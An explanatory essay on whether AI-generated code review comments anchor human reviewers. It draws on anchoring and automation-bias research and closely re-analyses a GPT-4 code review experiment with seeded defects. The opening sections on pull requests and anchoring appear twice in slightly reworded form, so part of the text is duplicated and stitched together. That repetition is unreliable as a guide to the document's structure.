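# How AI-generated review comments steer human code reviewers

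## What would it mean for a reviewer to be anchored on an AI's comments?

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a code change before the project accepts it. Reviewers look for defects, spread knowledge of the code, and decide whether the change is ready to join the shared version. Changes used to reach reviewers with little more than test results and style warnings attached. Now an AI system has often already commented on particular lines in full sentences, sometimes with replacement code ready to apply.

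An AI's comments could help a reviewer by pointing at a bug they would have missed. They could also draw attention away from the rest of the code. A reviewer who finds six marked lines may study those six and skim the other four hundred. Some comments are also wrong, and a reviewer who trusts one may break working code. There is little direct evidence on whether the help outweighs the harm. That evidence is also easy to misread, because people use "anchored" both for a reviewer who looks in the wrong place and for one who looks in the right place but reaches the wrong verdict.

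### The pull request, and what is already on it

A developer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request (engineers at Meta call it a diff), a page that shows the removed and added lines in each file. On the hosting site GitHub, a reviewer can write a general remark, comment on specific lines, or propose an exact edit that the author can apply with one click. GitHub's *Giving reviews* describes three ways to finish a review: "Comment" leaves feedback without a verdict, "Approve" signals that the change is ready to merge, and "Request changes" asks the author to fix something first.

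GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises reviewers to go one file at a time and mark each file as "Viewed", which collapses it and moves a progress bar. The bar moves just as far whether the reviewer read the file carefully or scrolled through it in two seconds, so careless review leaves very little trace.

An AI review comment looks much like a colleague's. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, usually finishes a review in under 30 seconds, according to GitHub. It labels each comment "High", "Medium" or "Low" in severity and, where it can, adds a suggested change. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a competing tool, describes a slower process. Several AI agents spend about 20 minutes looking for different kinds of bug and filtering out false alarms. The tool then posts the remaining findings on the relevant lines, marking bugs the author should fix before merging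 in red, minor issues ("nits") in yellow and bugs that were there before the change in purple. The documentation gives a sample finding on line 142 of a file that handles user sessions, where refreshing a login token can collide with logging out and leave stale sessions active. A reviewer can expand the comment to read the reasoning.

Both tools can start automatically when the author opens the pull request, so a colleague who reviews the change an hour later sees the AI's comments before reading any code. GitHub advertises this order as a benefit because Copilot can catch common issues before a person looks. In *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026), GitHub announced that every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment does not count towards a project's required approvals unless an administrator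 enables this.

AI code review is no longer niche. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot performs more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that over 12,000 organizations run it automatically on every pull request. It averages about 5.1 comments per review and makes no comment in 29% of them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that, in the company's internal use, 84% of pull requests that change more than 1,000 lines receive findings, with an average of 7.5, compared with 31% and an average of 0.5 for those under 50 lines. Seven or eight comments in a thousand lines leave nearly all of the code unflagged, meaning that no AI comment points to it. The central question about anchoring is how a reviewer treats this unflagged code. A reviewer may also take the absence of comments as a sign that the code has no problems, though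 nobody has promised that.

### Anchoring was about numbers

The term "anchoring" comes from experiments in which people made estimates and did not have to search for anything. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) used it for the finding that people who start from different values reach different estimates, each biased towards its starting point. In their best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

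People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that students multiplied the first few numbers and then did not adjust far enough upwards.

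These findings all concern what people conclude. The closest equivalent in code review would be a reviewer whose own verdict drifts towards Copilot's approval assessment, or who rates a bug as minor because the label beside it reads "Low". A reviewer who never looks at the unflagged function forty lines further down shows a different effect, on where people look. "Anchoring" is now used for both, which is harmless as long as nobody cites the 1974 wheel-of-fortune results as evidence that reviewers overlook unflagged code.

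An AI comment usually carries some information, whereas the number on the wheel carried none, and I think this difference matters more than the first.

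## What would it mean for a reviewer to be anchored on an AI's comments?

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a code change before the project accepts it. Reviewers look for defects, spread knowledge of the code, and decide whether the change is ready. Changes used to reach reviewers with little more than test results and style warnings attached. Now an AI system has often already commented on particular lines in full sentences, sometimes with replacement code ready to apply.

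An AI's comments could help a reviewer by pointing out a bug they would have missed. But a reviewer who sees six marked lines may study those and skim the other four hundred. Some comments are also wrong, and a reviewer who trusts one of these may break working code. There is little direct evidence on whether the comments do more good than harm. That evidence is also easy to misread, because "anchored" can describe either a reviewer who looks in the wrong place or one who looks in the right place but reaches the wrong verdict.

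### The pull request, and what is already on it

A developer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, a page showing the lines added and removed in each file. Engineers at Meta call it a diff. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer can write a general remark, comment on specific lines, or propose an exact edit that the author can apply with one click. GitHub's *Giving reviews* describes three ways to finish a review: "Comment" leaves feedback without a verdict, "Approve" signals that the change is ready to merge, and "Request changes" asks the author to fix something first.

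GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises reviewing one file at a time and marking each as "Viewed", which collapses the file and moves a progress bar. Neglect in code review leaves very little trace. The bar moves just as far whether the reviewer reads a file carefully or scrolls through it in two seconds.

An AI review comment looks much like a colleague's. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, usually finishes a review in under 30 seconds, according to GitHub. It labels each comment "High", "Medium" or "Low" in severity and suggests a change where it can. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a competing tool, describes a slower review of about 20 minutes. Several AI agents search for different kinds of bug, and a further step filters out false alarms. The tool then posts the remaining findings on the relevant lines, with a red marker for a bug the author should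 fix before merging, yellow for a minor issue (a "nit") and purple for a bug that predates the change. In one of the documentation's sample findings, on line 142 of a file that handles user sessions, refreshing a login token can collide with logging out and leave stale sessions active. A reviewer can expand the comment to read the reasoning.

Both tools can start automatically when the author opens the pull request, so a colleague who turns to the change an hour later sees the comments before reading any code. GitHub presents this order as a benefit because Copilot can catch common issues before a person looks. Every Copilot review now also shows the colleague an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, which GitHub announced on 1 September in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The assessment alone does not count towards a project's required approvals.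 Administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that do count, but that setting is off by default.

GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot performs more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that over 12,000 organizations run it automatically on every pull request. Copilot averages about 5.1 comments per review and makes none in 29% of reviews. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that, in the company's internal use, 84% of pull requests that change more than 1,000 lines receive findings, with an average of 7.5, compared with 31% and an average of 0.5 for those under 50 lines. Seven or eight comments in a thousand lines leave nearly all of the code unflagged, meaning that no AI comment points to it. Some reviewers may assume that unflagged code has no problems, though neither company promises this.

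### Anchoring began with numbers

The term "anchoring" comes from experiments in which people estimated quantities rather than searched for anything. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) used it for the finding that people who start from different values reach different estimates, each biased towards its starting value. In one demonstration, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, who said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

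People can also anchor on a number they worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that students multiplied the first few numbers and then did not adjust the result upwards far enough.

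All of this concerns what people conclude. The nearest counterpart in code review would be a reviewer whose own verdict moves towards Copilot's approval assessment, or who rates a bug as minor because it is labelled "Low". Never looking at an unflagged function further down the file is a matter of attention, not judgment. People now use "anchoring" for both, which does no harm as long as nobody cites the 1974 results as evidence about where people look.

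A second difference, which probably matters more, is that the number on the wheel carried no information, whereas an AI comment usually carries some. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, uses this point to criticize two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class while shown a statistical model's prediction. In the second experiment, workers who saw the model's predictions did worse than unaided workers on the cases the model got wrong, and Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring bias. But the experimenters had told the workers that the model was 85% accurate, when its real accuracy was around 60%. Relying on it was reasonable given what the workers knew. To match the unaided group on those cases, they would have had to ignore the model altogether and lose its help on the cases it got right.

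Collins's objection also applies to code review. A reviewer who reads an accurate comment and keeps it is using evidence. The reviewer is anchored only if the comments influence where they look or what they conclude more than the comments' accuracy justifies. Even then, the reviewer may be acting reasonably, since someone with ten minutes to review a large change has to read something first, but any defect they miss as a result still matters.

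### Missing what the tool missed

Research on cockpit automation offers terms that fit better. "Automation bias" is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on five studies, defines two kinds of error that result. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. A commission error is following an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite contrary signs.

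In code review, a reviewer commits an omission error by missing an unchecked array index that the AI did not comment on, and a commission error by accepting a suggested fix that introduces a bug. Some definitions of automation bias cover both errors, but *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) limits the term to incorrect advice and treats missing advice separately. The broader definition suits code review because one tool can cause both errors in a single pull request.

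Commission errors are errors of judgement, since the reviewer can see the faulty suggestion. Omission errors are harder to classify because they can have different causes. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe several in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, drawing partly on their own work on computer aids in mammography. The person may search less and never examine all the material, or may see the suspicious feature but now demand stronger signs before acting on it without a prompt. In the second case, a code reviewer might notice an unchecked index, reason that Copilot would have flagged a real problem, and move on. That omission is an error of judgement, because the reviewer did look at the code.

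Reviewers may also search less even if they don't trust the tool. Alberdi and colleagues point out that false prompts take time and mental effort to dismiss, and that a person under time pressure searches less. A reviewer who spends a quarter of an hour refuting bad comments may skim the rest of the change despite having no trust in the AI. Advice to trust the tool less would not help that reviewer. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for many working developers.

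In radiology, "satisfaction of search" is the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first one in the same image. It can occur without AI, because a radiologist's own finding can trigger it. The equivalent in code review would be a reviewer who confirms two good AI comments in a file and feels that the file is done. This would mainly affect the reviewer's search for other problems, and it could happen even when the AI's comments are correct.

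### Counting what was found and what was lost

Some bookkeeping makes these distinctions usable. Recall is the share of the defects present that a review finds. Let *a* be the share of defects that the AI flags, *k* the share of those correct flags that the reviewer keeps, and *u* the share of the unflagged defects that the reviewer still finds. Then, for a review with AI comments in view,

assisted recall = *k·a* + (1 − *a*)·*u*

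The first term covers the defects the reviewer finds through the comments, and the second covers those the reviewer finds without help from the comments. Anchoring on location means that *u* is lower than the share of those same defects the reviewer would have found if there had been no comments.

Suppose a change has 20 defects and the AI flags 8 of them, so *a* is 0.4. A reviewer working alone finds 10 defects, 4 that the AI also flags and 6 that it doesn't. If the reviewer now sees the AI's comments, keeps all 8 correct ones and searches for the other defects as well as before, the review finds 8 + 6 = 14. If it finds only 10, and the reviewer kept all 8 flags, then the reviewer found only 2 of the 12 unflagged defects, 4 fewer than when working alone. The most obvious explanation is that the comments drew attention away from the unflagged defects.

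Suppose instead that the reviewer alone would find all 8 of the flagged defects and only 2 of the others, perhaps because the AI catches only what any competent person would. Assisted review then also finds 8 + 2 = 10 defects, so the reviewer hasn't missed anything they would have found alone.

| What the reviewer would find alone | Correct flags kept | Unflagged defects found with AI comments | Total | Loss against undisturbed review |
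|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 flagged, 6 unflagged | 8 | 6 | 14 | None |
| 4 flagged, 6 unflagged | 8 | 2 | 10 | 4 unflagged defects |
| 4 flagged, 6 unflagged | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 correct comments dismissed |
| 8 flagged, 2 unflagged | 8 | 2 | 10 | None |

A total of 10 defects cannot prove anchoring on its own, because three quite different reviews end with that total. If we do not know how many of the AI's flagged defects the reviewer would have found alone, an undisturbed review could yield anywhere from 10 to 18 defects, so a total of 10 could mean that up to eight were missed.

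A reviewer who neglected the unflagged code and one who was never going to find those bugs look identical in the table, with 8 flags kept and 2 further defects found. Even a full breakdown of the assisted review can't distinguish them. To do that, a researcher needs other reviewers of similar skill to read the same code without AI comments, and has to score the defects the AI missed separately from the ones it flagged. Nobody can read the same change fresh twice, so in practice researchers have to compare randomly assigned groups instead of testing the same reviewer with and without comments.

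With such a control group the comparison splits neatly. Write *f* for the share of the flagged defects that reviewers find unaided and *u*₀ for their unaided share of the unflagged ones. The change in recall is then

*a*·(*k* − *f*) − (1 − *a*)·(*u*₀ − *u*)

which is a gain on flagged defects minus a loss on unflagged ones. In the second row of the table both parts equal 0.2, or four defects out of 20, and they cancel exactly. Someone who compared totals would see 10 against 10 and conclude that the comments had made no difference.

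The total can also rise while people neglect what the aid misses, as Skitka's first study shows. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events but failed to announce six. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for people without it. In the notation above, *u* was about 0.59, against 0.97 unaided. Yet the aided group gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 against 83.68, because the aid helped with many of the other events.

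That aid was silent on only 6% of events. If an AI reviewer missed 60% of the defects, as in the 20-defect example, a drop of the same size in *u* would lower the share of all defects found by more than 20 percentage points. The participants were students using a joystick, not professional developers, so this figure illustrates how the loss grows with the share of defects that the tool misses and is not a prediction about code review. The study does cast doubt on the explanation that people err because they think the machine is infallible. The experimenters had warned the participants that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right, and the participants on average estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%. They still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives.

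*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* used a comparable control condition in medicine. It reports that correct software advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did with no software.

The formula counts only defects that were already in the code, so a reviewer could have perfect recall and still accept a wrong suggestion that adds a new one. It also doesn't distinguish between searching less and raising the threshold for reporting a defect, since both lower *u*. The four defects missing from the second row therefore show lost attention only if the reviewer didn't notice them, rather than noticing them and choosing not to report them.

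### What a study can see

Counting the lines that reviewers comment on is easy and needs no special equipment. If assisted reviewers comment mostly on the lines the AI flagged, while unaided reviewers comment throughout the file, the AI's comments have clearly influenced where reviewers comment. But a reviewer can read an unflagged function closely, find no problems and write nothing, and this measure would wrongly count the function as neglected.

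Eye tracking measures attention more directly, because it records where reviewers look and for how long. But it can't show what they thought about a line. A reviewer who sees the unchecked index and decides the AI would have caught it can produce the same gaze record as one who reads the line and doesn't understand it.

Experimenters can calculate *k* and *u* only from the defects that reviewers find, and only if they know where all the defects are. They therefore plant defects (called seeded defects), usually in small programs that a participant can finish in one sitting. This makes the experiments less realistic, because planted bugs may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and a short program has less unflagged code for reviewers to neglect. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) gave professional developers comments from GPT-4. They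 used seeded defects and also recorded where the reviewers commented, how long they took and how confident they were.

Companies and studies of working projects tend to count how often people act on the comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments led to code changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. GitHub tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to Copilot's comments and whether developers resolve the flagged issues before merging. These measures cover only flagged code, so a tool could score well even if every reviewer ignored the rest of the change. People may also act on a comment that is wrong, and the person who acts is often the developer who wrote the change, whose behaviour is weak evidence of the reviewer's.

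Review time is the most ambiguous of these measures. A shorter review may mean that the comments saved work or that the reviewer skipped half the files. Total time can also stay the same when a reviewer spends ten minutes less on unflagged code and ten minutes more checking the AI's claims. Measuring time per file or per function would help, but it has the same problem as measuring gaze.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for evaluations that compare human-only, AI-only and combined review, and that measure whether AI support helps reviewers focus on important issues or amplifies shallow reviewing. The three-way comparison closely matches the bookkeeping. If all three groups work on the same code with the same known defects, the AI alone gives *a*, the unaided reviewers give *f* and *u*₀, and the assisted reviewers give *k* and *u*. Without the unaided group, researchers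 can't tell a distracted reviewer from one who would have missed the bug anyway.

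## What happened when professional developers reviewed code with an AI's comments in front of them?

Tufano and colleagues included unaided reviewers, which makes their experiment the nearest thing to a direct test of anchoring on an AI's comments. They first posted it in November 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), two of whom worked on the experiment, describe it in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* as showing that a ready-made AI review is "counterproductive" because it pushes reviewers to look only where the AI pointed and to overlook problems elsewhere.

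In the experiment, reviewers who started from an AI's review mostly commented where the AI had commented. It is much less certain that they overlooked defects they would otherwise have found, because that conclusion depends on a subtraction in which one of the numbers is missing.

### Small programs with 48 seeded defects

Tufano and colleagues invited 82 developers. Forty accepted, and 32 of them completed 96 reviews between them. The analysis uses 72 of those reviews, written by 29 people, so that each of the three conditions has 24 reviews covering the same programs equally often. Of the 29, 28 were working developers and one was a former developer who had gone back to university. They had a median of ten years' programming experience, although three had never taken part in a code review.

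The researchers asked each participant to review three programs, all in Java or all in Python, each under a different condition. The six programs in the study, each written in both languages, included a maze generator, a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. The versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers kept them short and avoided specialist knowledge so that a participant could understand and review one in a single sitting.

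They then planted 48 defects across the twelve versions, between one and seven in each. Going by the published percentages, 34 made the code harder to maintain, for example through duplicated code or documentation that didn't match it, and 14 affected how the program worked. In one of the more serious cases, a converter used base 8 to produce hexadecimal numbers, which need base 16. The researchers modelled this mix on an earlier taxonomy of what reviewers find in practice, and they avoided anything as obvious as a crash.

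In the first condition, participants reviewed the program with no AI comments. In the second, they started from a review that GPT-4 wrote after the researchers asked it for a detailed one through ChatGPT Plus. In the third, they started from a review that covered every seeded defect. The researchers wrote its comments, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told participants that the review was generated automatically. It represented a future tool that misses nothing important.

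Participants worked in a code editor, where they could run the program and its tests. The supplied comments were already attached to the relevant lines when participants began. They could delete or reword these comments and add their own, and the comments that remained at the end counted as their review.

| Measure | Unaided | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied at the start (mean) | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
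| Supplied issues kept (mean) | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of seeded defects found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence on a scale of 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

### Reviewers kept most of GPT-4's issues

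Tufano and colleagues report that participants kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. The means in the table give a lower figure of 81% (7.1 out of 8.8). Both can be right, because the researchers recorded a percentage for each review, and averaging those percentages gives a review with three AI issues the same weight as one with fourteen. For example, if one reviewer keeps all 4 issues and another keeps 9 of 14, their percentages average 82%, but together they kept 13 of 18, or 72%. The gap between 89% and 81% is what one would expect if participants rejected a larger share of the issues in longer lists.

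GPT-4's lists varied a lot in length. It raised 14 issues in the Java maze generator, which had one seeded defect, and none in the Python stopwatch, which had four. An empty list has no percentage of issues kept. The 89% average would be slightly higher if that list were counted as fully kept than if it were left out.

The paper assumes that reviewers who kept a comment considered it valid. That is a generous reading, because they had to act to remove a comment but not to keep it, so a comment left in place might have been checked carefully or not at all. The same design makes the result hard to apply to pull requests, where Copilot's comments appear under its own name and a human reviewer doesn't have to adopt or delete them.

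The 89% retention figure is also weak evidence about whether people accept wrong comments, because it combines GPT-4's valid issues with others too vague to be right or wrong. Participants given the complete review, where every supplied comment pointed to a real defect, kept nearly all of them. So they seem to have been willing to accept correct comments, which matters for the recall calculation below.

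### The comments converged, but did the reading?

Across the 24 unaided reviews, developers commented on 484 distinct lines. Across the 24 reviews that started from GPT-4's comments, they commented on 371, or 23% fewer. For the Java number converter, the paper maps the comments of three reviewers from each group. The unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where no one else in their group had commented, and each of them raised at least one. The assisted reviewers raised three such issues, and one of them raised none.

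Reviewers who saw GPT-4's comments commented on about as much code as unaided reviewers, but they agreed more about which code to comment on. After adjustment for the program and the reviewer's experience, assisted reviewers commented on about 5 more lines per review, with a standard error of 12, which is no clear difference.

Some of that agreement was built into the experiment, because everyone who reviewed a given program with GPT-4's help received the same GPT-4 review. If three people each keep the same nine comments, their final reviews will overlap on those lines even if all three also read the rest of the program carefully. The drop from 484 to 371 therefore reflects both the reviewers' own behaviour and the review they were all given, and the two effects can't be separated using the line counts.

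The lines people commented on also don't show which lines they read. Even in the unaided reviews, participants together commented on only about one in six of the roughly 3,000 lines in the twelve versions. The software logged events such as opening files and switching tabs, which cannot show what someone was reading within a file.

A fairer test is to count the issues reviewers added themselves. Reviews done with GPT-4's comments averaged 11.8 issues, 7.1 from GPT-4 and 4.7 from the reviewer. Unaided reviewers averaged 7.7. Overlap could explain the difference of three, because an unaided reviewer's 7.7 would include some issues that GPT-4 also raised, and an assisted reviewer had no reason to write those out again. Three such issues per review would account for the whole difference.

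For the complete review, the same subtraction leaves 5.6 issues that reviewers added to the four they were given. Unaided reviewers found around half of the seeded defects, about two per program, so roughly 5.7 of their 7.7 issues were other things. Reviewers who started with a list of every seeded defect therefore reported about as many other problems as those who started with nothing. This is rough arithmetic on averages, and the paper doesn't make the comparison, but it counts somewhat against the idea that comments on some lines stop reviewers from looking at others. Perhaps reviewers are more willing to keep searching after four comments than after nine.

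### Half the defects, with or without GPT-4

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the seeded defects on average. Participants who started from those reviews finished with a median of 50%, the same as participants who had no help. Tufano and colleagues, who found this result the most worrying, concluded that seeing the AI's review had biased participants' behaviour, so that they found barely any seeded defects beyond the ones it had given them.

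The recall formula gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose that reviewers keep all of GPT-4's correct flags, and that unaided people find half of the flagged defects and half of the unflagged ones. If GPT-4's comments don't disturb their search, the expected recall is

0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71

The observed figure was 0.50, and solving 0.42 + 0.58·*u* = 0.50 gives a *u* of about 0.14. On these assumptions, reviewers found only about 14% of the defects that GPT-4 had missed, whereas they would have found 50% of them alone.

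The 14% is unreliable, however, because the calculation mixes an average (42%) with a median (50%). *u* would be 22% if the average recall of assisted reviewers was really 55%, and 5% if it was 45%. Medians are particularly crude here because several versions contained only one, two or three seeded defects. A reviewer of the Java tic-tac-toe game, which had two, could only score 0%, 50% or 100%, and scores like these easily produce a median of 50%.

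The result also depends on how many correct flags reviewers kept. Using the reported 89% instead of 100% lowers the expected recall to 66% and raises *u* to 22%. Using 81% gives an expected recall of 63% and a *u* of 28%. Participants kept nearly every comment in the complete review, so a value near 100% is a reasonable guess for correct flags, and the original 71% is probably the better benchmark.

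The most serious problem is the assumption that people and GPT-4 find defects independently. GPT-4 may mostly have flagged defects that reviewers would have found anyway. In the extreme case, reviewers working alone would find every defect that GPT-4 flagged, which is 42% of all defects. Since they find 50% in total, they would find only 14% of the defects that GPT-4 didn't flag, the same share that assisted reviewers found.

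The table below shows four possibilities, assuming that reviewers keep all correct flags and that 42% and 50% are averages. In every row, assisted reviewers find 14% of the unflagged defects.

| Flagged defects people would find alone | Unflagged defects people would find alone | Share of people's own finds that GPT-4 also flagged | Loss of recall on unflagged defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68% | 21% | 31.5 points |
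| 50% | 50% | 42% | 21 points |
| 75% | 32% | 63% | 10.5 points |
| 100% | 14% | 84% | None |

The loss is measured in percentage points of all seeded defects. These rows range from a large loss of search to none, and any of them would produce the published result.

### Did GPT-4 find what people would have found anyway?

Evidence from real projects makes the 84% required for the last row of the table look unlikely. Crupi and colleagues collected 447 comments in which human reviewers had asked for improvements to 179 pull requests in open-source projects. They asked ChatGPT-4 Turbo, a model closely related to the one in the experiment, to review the same changes. It made the same recommendation as the human in 45 cases, or 10%. The total rises to 103, or 23%, if we include cases where it found the same kind of problem in the same place but proposed a different or vaguer fix.

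Most of ChatGPT's comments also had no human counterpart. It produced 1,290 comments on these changes, and 1,189 of them matched nothing a human had written. The researchers examined 292 of the unmatched comments and judged 115 to be meaningful. One caught a bug that the human reviewers had missed, in which code meant to shorten one piece of text overwrote another with it. If those 292 comments are typical, people had raised only about one in six of ChatGPT's meaningful points, which is lower than the 25% in the first row of the table.

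That row can't be taken directly as the answer, because the conditions differed. ChatGPT saw one file at a time from large projects, whereas in the experiment it could see a whole small program. (When given more files from the large projects, it matched fewer of the human comments.) Human reviewers on real projects also leave out many things they notice, because nobody wants dozens of comments on minor matters such as logging. The participants in the experiment knew that their task was to find problems, so they probably wrote down more of what they saw. The experiment's seeded defects were also in short, familiar programs, where an easy defect is likely to be easy for everyone to find.

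The same uncertainty affects the count of issues that reviewers added themselves. If GPT-4 duplicated between 10% and 23% of the issues an unaided reviewer reports, the assisted reviewers fell short by about one or two issues per review. If it duplicated 42%, its success rate on the seeded defects, there was no shortfall.

It therefore seems more likely than not that reviewers neglected the unflagged code to some extent, though how much is unknown. Tufano and colleagues have published their data, including GPT-4's reviews, so settling the question wouldn't require a new experiment. Someone could mark each seeded defect as flagged or unflagged and count how many of each kind the unaided reviewers found. The published analysis doesn't separate the two kinds.

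### What 24 reviews per condition can rule out

Tufano and colleagues also used a logistic regression to analyze whether reviewers found the seeded defects. It estimates how each factor changes the odds of finding a given defect, accounting for the program, the programming language, the type of defect and the reviewer's experience, and it doesn't rely on the coarse medians. The coefficient for having GPT-4's review was −0.004, which means almost no effect.

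The estimate's standard error was 0.351, though, so the 95% interval runs from about half the odds of finding a defect without GPT-4 to about double. If unaided reviewers find a defect half the time, reviewers with GPT-4's help might find it anywhere from 33% to 66% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with GPT-4 making no difference, helping a good deal or doing real harm.

The 71% expected if detection were independent and search undisturbed falls just outside the interval. The data are therefore some evidence against that combination, which "no significant difference" alone wouldn't tell us, but the evidence isn't very strong. The published model has no term for the individual reviewer, even though one person's successes and failures in the same program are hardly independent of each other. A model that allowed for this would probably give a wider interval, which might include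 71%. The researchers warn that the study may be too small and ask for replications.

By contrast, the effect of the complete review was so large that sample size hardly matters. Its coefficient of 4.71 means that the odds of reporting a seeded defect were about a hundred times higher. It is unsurprising that people report more defects when given a list of them, but the result also shows that developers don't dismiss whatever a machine tells them. The benefit they got from the AI's review depended heavily on its contents.

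### Minor issues and longer reviews

GPT-4's help didn't increase the number of seeded defects found, so the extra issues in those reviews must have been something else. Two outside developers, with 16 and 7 years' experience, rated the issues from 1 (no need to fix it before approval) to 3 (a showstopper). The seeded defects averaged 2.2, the additional issues that unaided participants found averaged 1.8, and the additional issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. One GPT-4 comment that both raters scored 1 praised a method's logic and suggested that the method might benefit from explanatory comments.

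The paper concludes from these ratings that GPT-4's reviews led people to report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. This is broadly fair, but "high-severity" here means the seeded defects as a group, and most of those were maintainability problems with a middling average score. The statistically significant difference was between the seeded defects and the additional issues, while the gap between people's extra issues and GPT-4's was only 0.2 points. The two raters also agreed only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.315, where 1 is perfect agreement), although they gave opposite extremes in just 5% of cases.

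The reviews were also longer, averaging 28 sentences when they began with GPT-4's comments and 16 when unaided, for roughly the same number of lines of code. The developer who wrote the code has to read the whole review, and measures of the reviewer's time don't include the time this takes.

Reviewers didn't save time either. Average review time was 42 minutes unaided, 56 with GPT-4's review and 57 with the complete one. None of these differences was statistically significant. The medians for the first two conditions were only five minutes apart, so a few very slow reviews probably account for much of the 14-minute gap between their averages. The researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors, which left about 20 per condition. The figures show no sign of a time saving, but there are too few of them to support the researchers' claim that their result "debunks" the idea that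 automated review saves time.

Part of the extra time went on comments. Participants with the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing them, while unaided participants spent an average of 12 minutes writing them. All the supplied comments were correct, but the reviewers couldn't know that without checking.

The timings show no sign of skimming either. The researchers measured time spent on the code separately from time spent writing comments and running the program, and found no significant difference between conditions. This is weak evidence, because reviewers could still have spent almost all of that time on the flagged lines.

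Reviewers' confidence barely differed between conditions, with means of 3.5, 3.7 and 3.8 out of 5 and a median of 4 in each. Participants who had reported nearly all the seeded defects felt about as sure of their reviews as those who had reported half, so a team could not have used confidence to tell which reviews had missed more. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence comes from understanding the program, and that pointing out problems doesn't help reviewers understand it.

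On the strength of all this, the researchers recommend bringing in the AI's review only after the human one. They didn't test that arrangement.

### An old model and no replication

GPT-4 is long out of date as a code reviewer. In this experiment it worked from a one-sentence prompt and missed more than half of the seeded defects, including the hexadecimal bug. Current tools appear to focus on different things. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that 43.3% of the comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, concern functional defects, which human reviewers rarely comment on in ordinary review. Researchers have also moved on to harder tests of the models alone. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), for example, tests Claude 5.5 models on patches that look plausible but are wrong.

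A better tool would change the result even if reviewers behaved the same way. On the harshest reading of the experiment, reviewers find only 14% of the defects the AI misses. At that rate, a tool that flags 80% of defects would bring assisted recall to about 83%, compared with 50% for people working alone. But reviewers might search even less if the tool is usually right, and we can't tell from an experiment with GPT-4 whether they would.

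There appears to be no published replication with a model from 2025 or 2026. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cited the GPT-4 experiment as the controlled evidence that AI reviews redirect reviewers' attention. More recent experiments cover related questions. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of reviewers reading code labelled as AI-written, while *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) asked people to judge a single proposed revision. Buyakofu, Singh and Bacchelli have recruited participants for an experiment in which people review two pieces of Java code and can consult a built-in AI when they choose. That is closer to the GPT-4 experiment, but the reviewers don't open a program and find nine comments already there.

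## Do comments from other people steer reviewers in the same way?

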